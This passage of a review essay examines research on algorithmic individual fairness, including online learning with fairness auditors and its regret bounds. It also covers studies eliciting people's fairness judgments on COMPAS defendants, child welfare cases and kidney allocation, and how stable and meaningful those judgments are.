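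An algorithm with low regret on the enlarged data can't do worse than its benchmark in many rounds. Bechavod, Jung and Wu derive bounds proportional to √T, where T is the number of rounds, for both the learner's extra errors and the number of rounds with a violation. A hundred times as many rounds would then bring only about ten times as many violations.

The bound on violations has a gap, however. If the learner is more accurate than the fair policy in rounds without complaints, that advantage can offset complaints in other rounds. An earlier version of the paper overlooked this. The January 2022 version acknowledges the error and assumes that the learner does no better than the best fair policy over the rounds without violations. The authors argue that a large advantage is unlikely when the auditor's views fit well with accurate prediction, or when the batches resemble one another. That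 is reasonable, but the result then depends on a condition the designer can't verify in advance.

Under the same assumption, they also prove that if all arrivals are independent draws from one population, the average of all the policies used is fair to nearly all random pairs of new people from that population. Both the share of exceptions and the extra tolerance needed shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so making each ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The extra tolerance is necessary because each policy may be unfair to a different small set of pairs, and the average could be slightly unfair to pairs in all of these sets. With the extra tolerance, a pair counts as an exception only if many of the policies were unfair to it.

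### Adaptive penalties and several auditors

Bechavod replaces the fixed number of copies with a penalty that adjusts as complaints come in. A fixed penalty has to be high enough for the strictest possible auditor, and a high penalty slows down learning. His algorithm raises the penalty by gradient descent after a violation and otherwise lets it decline, much as the offline game adjusts τ. The learner's extra errors grow as √T, and the number of rounds with violations grows as T^(3/4). The bound on violations is weaker than √T because his proof allows for the largest credit the learner could build up. As a result, the proof does not need the assumption of the 2022 version.

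Bechavod also says that his earlier paper with Jung and Wu has bounds of T^(7/9) for an algorithm that relies on an oracle, but the 2022 version of that paper states √T for such an algorithm. The table uses T^(7/9) and compares the bounds at a million rounds. It leaves out factors that grow with the batch size and the complexity of the classifiers, so only the comparison is meaningful.

| Algorithm | Extra errors | Rounds with violations |
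|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty (2020) | T^(7/9) ≈ 46,000 | T^(7/9) ≈ 46,000 |
| Adaptive penalty (2024), favouring accuracy | T^(1/2) = 1,000 | T^(3/4) ≈ 32,000 |
| Adaptive penalty (2024), balanced | T^(2/3) = 10,000 | T^(2/3) = 10,000 |
| Adaptive penalty (2024), true labels only for people approved | T^(2/3) = 10,000 | T^(5/6) = 100,000 |

The last row covers a common situation in lending, where the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A violation in one round out of ten is a serious drawback of working without those labels, though Bechavod's bounds still improve on the ones he and Roth obtained for this setting in 2023.

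Bechavod also reduces the computation, but only in long runs. The oracle returns one classifier at a time, while the auditor needs to see each person's chance, so the learner must draw many classifiers to estimate those chances. For a run of T rounds, the earlier method made T oracle calls in every round. The number of calls in Bechavod's method depends mainly on the auditor's sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.1, with ten people per round and a 5% risk of failure, his formula gives about 127,000 calls per round for a million rounds. For 10,000 rounds it gives about 97,000 calls per round, more than the 10,000 the earlier method needed.

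These bounds also hold for panels with a monotone voting rule, because such a panel is equivalent to a single auditor, who may be a different one for each pair. A lone auditor, or a panel member with a veto, only has to name one unfair pair, but under majority rule every member must report every pair they object to. Otherwise, three loan officers who all object to the same pair might each name a different pair they also object to, and the one they agree on would go unreported. In a batch of ten people, each officer has to check 45 pairs in every round.

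Both online methods compare only people who arrive in the same round. Suppose Alice applies on Monday and gets a 90% chance of a loan, while Bob applies on Tuesday and gets 40%. Even if every auditor considers them equals, no constraint covers the pair. Bechavod explains this restriction by citing Swati Gupta and Vijay Kamble, who showed that if the constraints also had to hold across rounds, the learner's extra errors would unavoidably grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

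## What people answered in two studies

Jung and colleagues tried their method on the 5,829 defendants in the COMPAS data, from Broward County, Florida. Police arrested 46% of them again within two years, not counting traffic and municipal violations. The judges were 43 undergraduates. Each read a description of the data and the prediction task, then said for each of 50 random pairs of defendants whether a classifier should treat the two equally.

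The students saw each defendant's sex, age, race, juvenile and adult record and the severity of the charge, but not whether police had arrested the person again. They received no guidance about fairness, so they could ignore race, for instance, or discount the records of minority defendants because they believed police watch minorities more closely. But they could only say whether two defendants should be treated equally, so the study did not test the ordered judgments that the same paper proposes. A "no" could mean that one defendant deserved better treatment or only that the student had no view.

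Wu and colleagues trained linear classifiers separately for each student. They set the violation budget η to zero, so that every constraint was binding, and varied the pair tolerance γ from 0 to 1. All the results are for the training data, because they considered the loss of accuracy and the differences between students separate questions from generalisation.

### What the students' demands cost

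The algorithm consistently converged quickly, but the loss of accuracy varied widely among students. Without constraints, the best linear classifier misclassified 32% of the defendants. For some students, each reduction in γ raised the error almost in proportion, which is the worst possible tradeoff. For others, unfairness fell sharply with barely any loss of accuracy.

Students could constrain as many of their 50 pairs as they liked, so some may have had higher error simply because they constrained more. At γ = 0.3, the correlation between a student's number of constraints and the resulting error was 0.69, though error still varied by nearly 8 percentage points among students with about 16 constraints. The correlation was lower, at 0.489, when the researchers counted only constraints on pairs in which police rearrested just one defendant, even though treating such a pair equally seems bound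 to reduce accuracy. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the nature of the constraints rather than from their number or their conflict with the true labels. This goes too far in dismissing the number, since a correlation of 0.69 means that it alone accounts for nearly half of the variation in error.

The classifier's linear form may explain much of the rest, though Wu and colleagues don't discuss this. If the designer could relabel one defendant without affecting any other, meeting 16 constraints would take at most 16 changed labels and add less than 0.3 percentage points to the error. A linear rule can't make such exceptions. If a student wants equal treatment for a man with no prior offences and a man with ten, the rule has to give prior offences less weight for everyone or offset them with some other attribute, whatever the two men went on to do. That would explain why a few answers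 can raise the error so much, and why the true labels of the constrained pairs matter less than one would expect. The trade-off curves therefore reflect the choice of linear classifiers as well as the students' opinions. A very flexible classifier could meet the same constraints with almost no added error on the training data and do nothing for any other pair, so the effect of fairness on error is harder to separate from generalisation than Wu and colleagues assume.

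The authors also compared the students' demands with a standard group measure, the gap in false positive rates between two racial groups. They computed this gap for each student and each pair of groups at eleven values of γ. The gap between Caucasian and African American defendants tended to be smaller when enforcement was stricter, and the link was much weaker for other pairs. Any constraints that push the classifier towards treating everyone alike will tend to shrink this gap, so the result doesn't show that the students cared about it. A comparison with randomly chosen constraints would have helped, but the authors don't report one.

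### Two figures that need care

Jung and colleagues give 0.5 as the worst error under the students' constraints, the same as random guessing. The paper does not mention that a classifier predicting "no rearrest" for everyone satisfies every constraint and is wrong only about the 46% whom police rearrested. The best achievable error therefore cannot exceed 46% under any set of constraints. If the algorithm actually returned errors near 50%, its learning heuristic missed an easy improvement.

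At γ = 0.3 the ceiling on error is still lower, at about 42%, because the designer can use the most accurate classifier 30% of the time and predict "no rearrest" for everyone the rest of the time (0.3 × 32% + 0.7 × 46%). The paper compares the 8-point spread among students with about 16 constraints to a range of 18 points, but the possible range was only about 10 points. Its finding that similar numbers of constraints can raise error by very different amounts is therefore, if anything, stronger than stated.

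The other figure comes from pooling the constraints of all 43 students, 1,432 in total, as if the students were a panel. The researchers set γ to 0 and varied η, which let the algorithm choose which constraints to break. It reached the unconstrained error of 32% with an average violation of roughly 25%. The researchers take this to mean that about a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. That follows if the classifier gives everybody a definite label, because every gap is then 0 or 1, and an average of 0.25 means that the classifier breaks a quarter of the constraints completely and keeps the rest. A designer who dropped that quarter could then use the most accurate classifier. But the algorithm outputs a mixture. If it mixes several rules of about equal accuracy that disagree about different people, every constrained pair could have a gap of 0.25, and no small set of constraints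 would cause the difficulty.

The inference also depends on whether the 1,432 constraints are students' answers or ordered pairs, which the paper does not specify. Each demand for equal treatment produces two ordered pairs, and a classifier can break only one of them, because only one of the two people can be ahead. If the constraints are answers, the most accurate classifier overrode 358 of the 1,432. If they are ordered pairs, they come from 716 answers, and the classifier overrode half of them. A total of 716 works out at about 17 answers per student, close to the 16 in the paper's own example, while 1,432 works out at about 33. With 716 answers, the result would be discouraging. Any classifier separates at most about half of all randomly chosen pairs, so the students' judgments about who should be treated alike would have matched the most accurate classifier no better than chance.

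### Twelve interviews about child welfare

The students gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether a student who separated two defendants was thinking of race, age or criminal record. Stapleton and Wu helped to run a follow-up study that did ask for reasons, *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021). The researchers interviewed four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, about a tool modelled on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since 2016, the Allegheny tool has given staff at a Pennsylvania county's child abuse hotline a risk score for each report, which they consider when deciding whether to investigate. The researchers used synthetic data based on the county's records and reduced the score to two labels, high risk and low risk.

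Each interview lasted about 90 minutes. Participants explored the tool's three views and said aloud what they were thinking. One view showed two cases side by side. Another placed every case on a line according to its similarity to a chosen case, and participants could change how much each attribute counted. The third showed error rates and other statistics for any groups the participant wanted to compare.

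The interviewers also asked about three group criteria. Statistical parity requires equal rates of high-risk labels across groups, unawareness requires the algorithm to ignore an attribute such as race, and equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Participants judged each criterion for five attributes, including the child's age and the family's race. Support was 66.7% for equalized odds, 43.3% for statistical parity and 41.7% for unawareness. The lead is modest, because every participant gave the same answer about equalized odds for all five attributes, so the 66.7% represents eight people out of twelve.

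Even those eight may not have agreed with one another, because participants understood the questions differently. Some took "should a fair algorithm have equal rates?" to mean "are equal rates enough for fairness?", others "does fairness require equal rates?", and others "should someone force the algorithm to have equal rates?" One parent answered "no" to statistical parity on every attribute because balancing the rates on purpose would be "manipulating the situation", but might have been happy with equal rates that arose without intervention.

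The reasons also show that some people with the same aim gave opposite answers. One parent wanted the algorithm to ignore race because using it "opens up... room for systemic racism". A social work student wanted it to use race to "negate any... racial biases". Both wanted to prevent racial bias but disagreed about how an algorithm would use the information, and a tally of yes and no answers shows only that they answered differently.

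For individual fairness, participants compared 14 fixed pairs of cases before seeing any predictions. They could ask for the same label for both cases, ask for a high-risk label for only one, or decline to choose. The table gives five of the pairs.

| What differed between the cases | Answers |
|---|---|
| Type of allegation, perpetrator's age | All 12 prioritised the more serious allegation |
| Family's race, earlier referrals | 11 prioritised the case with more referrals |
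| Child's age | 6 prioritised the younger child, 5 wanted equal priority |
| Number of parents, wealth of the area, perpetrator's relationship to the child | 6 prioritised the child of a single parent in the poorer area, 5 wanted equal priority |
| Number of parents, child's age and gender | 5 prioritised the younger boy with two parents, 3 the older girl with one parent, 4 wanted equal priority |

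Cheng and colleagues report little agreement in most scenarios, and only the pair with the more serious allegation produced a unanimous answer. But unanimity is a demanding standard, and a majority gave the same answer on 11 of the 14 pairs, including five on which at least ten of the twelve participants agreed. Most wanted equal priority when cases differed only in the family's race, the child's gender or the perpetrator's gender. The hard cases were those where people agreed that an attribute mattered but disagreed about whether it justified different treatment. For example, all the participants counted the child's age among the more important attributes, but they split almost evenly when cases differed only in age.

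### What a bare answer leaves out

Some participants built a story around each case and filled in missing facts, such as what kind of abuse had probably taken place. Others went through the differences between the cases one by one. One of them found that race favoured one case while public assistance and local wealth favoured the other, and decided "two to one". Jung and colleagues would turn both kinds of answer into the same constraint, though an answer based on a story might rest on a fact that isn't in the data.

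In child welfare, it also isn't obvious which label is better, because a high-risk label can bring help to a child and an investigation to the family. One participant wanted people of colour to have priority because the system should help those who need it. Critics of the system often call it biased because a large share of the children it investigates and places in foster care are Black. The answer "A must do at least as well as B" would protect A from a low-risk label on the participant's view and from a high-risk label on the critics' view.

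Participants also did not always compare cases. One called a low-risk label unfair because the child had a single parent accused of substance abuse. When the interviewer asked whether a similar case had prompted this, she said the label was just unfair. Her complaint was about correctness, which Jung and colleagues deliberately leave to the learning algorithm. People who object to individual errors may find a questionnaire about pairs irrelevant.

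Participants also found the comparisons tiring. They struggled to weigh several differences at once, and one parent said it would be easier if only one thing changed. The interviewers had already left out most of the more than 100 attributes in the real screening process. The undergraduates in the COMPAS study judged random pairs of defendants, who would usually differ in several ways, and had no interviewer to notice if they were struggling.

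The interviews are useful for showing how differently people can think when they give the same answer. They can't show how common any of these views are, because the sample was small and, for ethical reasons, included no children and no parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system.

### Asking the same people again

Neither study asked anyone the same question again on another day. The best evidence on repeated answers concerns a different moral choice, which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes reordered. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 participants analysed, people gave their usual answer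 at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

These figures understate the risk of asking only once. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time and their answers are independent, their answers on two different days will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). People took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one pair compared with 9.1 for their usual answer, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. Answers changed most when a person's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

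Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs on average. Models of two different people, trained on all their sessions, agreed on 73%. Training on only 60 answers causes some disagreement, but models trained on answers generated by a perfectly consistent rule agreed on 89%.

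*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, confirmed the pattern. The 404 people analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time. They did so more often when the pairs had more trade-offs. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable people, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate as later answers came in.

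Some changes may have been improvements. The more stable participants came to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or perhaps because they were working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that no one can tell which from the choices alone. A designer would want to discard the later answers if the judge was tired but keep them if the judge had reflected.

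Asking people for their reasons would help, but it can also change their answers. In interviews about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds while reasoning about whether an attribute was relevant. When the interviewer asked why, two of them reversed their view of whether a patient's dependants should count. Four participants wanted more information and said it might change their judgment. Cheng and colleagues' think-aloud method may also have shaped some of the views it recorded.

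The kidney studies forced a choice between two patients, while the COMPAS students could ask for equal treatment, so the rates of change may not apply to the students. But with η set to zero, the COMPAS study would have handled any instability poorly. If a student would answer one question in ten differently a week later, five of the 50 answers would change, which could replace nearly a third of the constraints for a student who had 16.

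### Changing the question

How researchers pose the question probably also matters. In their credit-rating study, Luo and colleagues let participants choose one of eight ready-made fairness metrics for each attribute or design their own. Participants made 128 choices. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times. It roughly requires that a person's result stay the same if an attribute such as gender were different. Participants designed their own rule 28 times, and 20 of the 26 used more than one metric. By contrast, people in the child welfare interviews answered yes or no to each of three criteria, and they mostly gave the same answer for every attribute.

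That contrast fits the idea that people draw finer distinctions when they have more options, but the subject and the participants differed too. The same problem affects Cheng and colleagues' comparison with an earlier study of criminal risk and skin cancer screening. Members of the public in that study came closest to endorsing statistical parity, which only 43.3% of the child welfare answers supported. To isolate the effect of the question, researchers would have to vary only the question.

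Kearns and Roth are now involved in a project on this problem. *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, describes a tool that reduces the choice to setting risk thresholds and shows users how each setting trades one fairness measure against another. The researchers plan to study which settings people consider fair and whether the tool's design affects that opinion. The Mack Institute at the Wharton School lists the project as a funded research proposal.

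Other researchers doubt that answering set questions amounts to participation. Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023), in *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, survey how researchers go from collecting preferences to claiming participatory design, and propose ten axes for judging how much people without technical training take part. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, examine algorithms that assign pupils to schools. They argue that satisfying individual preferences for scarce places may hold back social justice, and that adding up preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm.

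The COMPAS questionnaire gave students no way to say that courts should not use such predictions at all. The child welfare interviewers invited objections of this kind, and participants responded by asking for information the tool lacked. One wanted to know why a family was receiving public assistance, since it could mean that the family was struggling or that it was getting help that protected the child.
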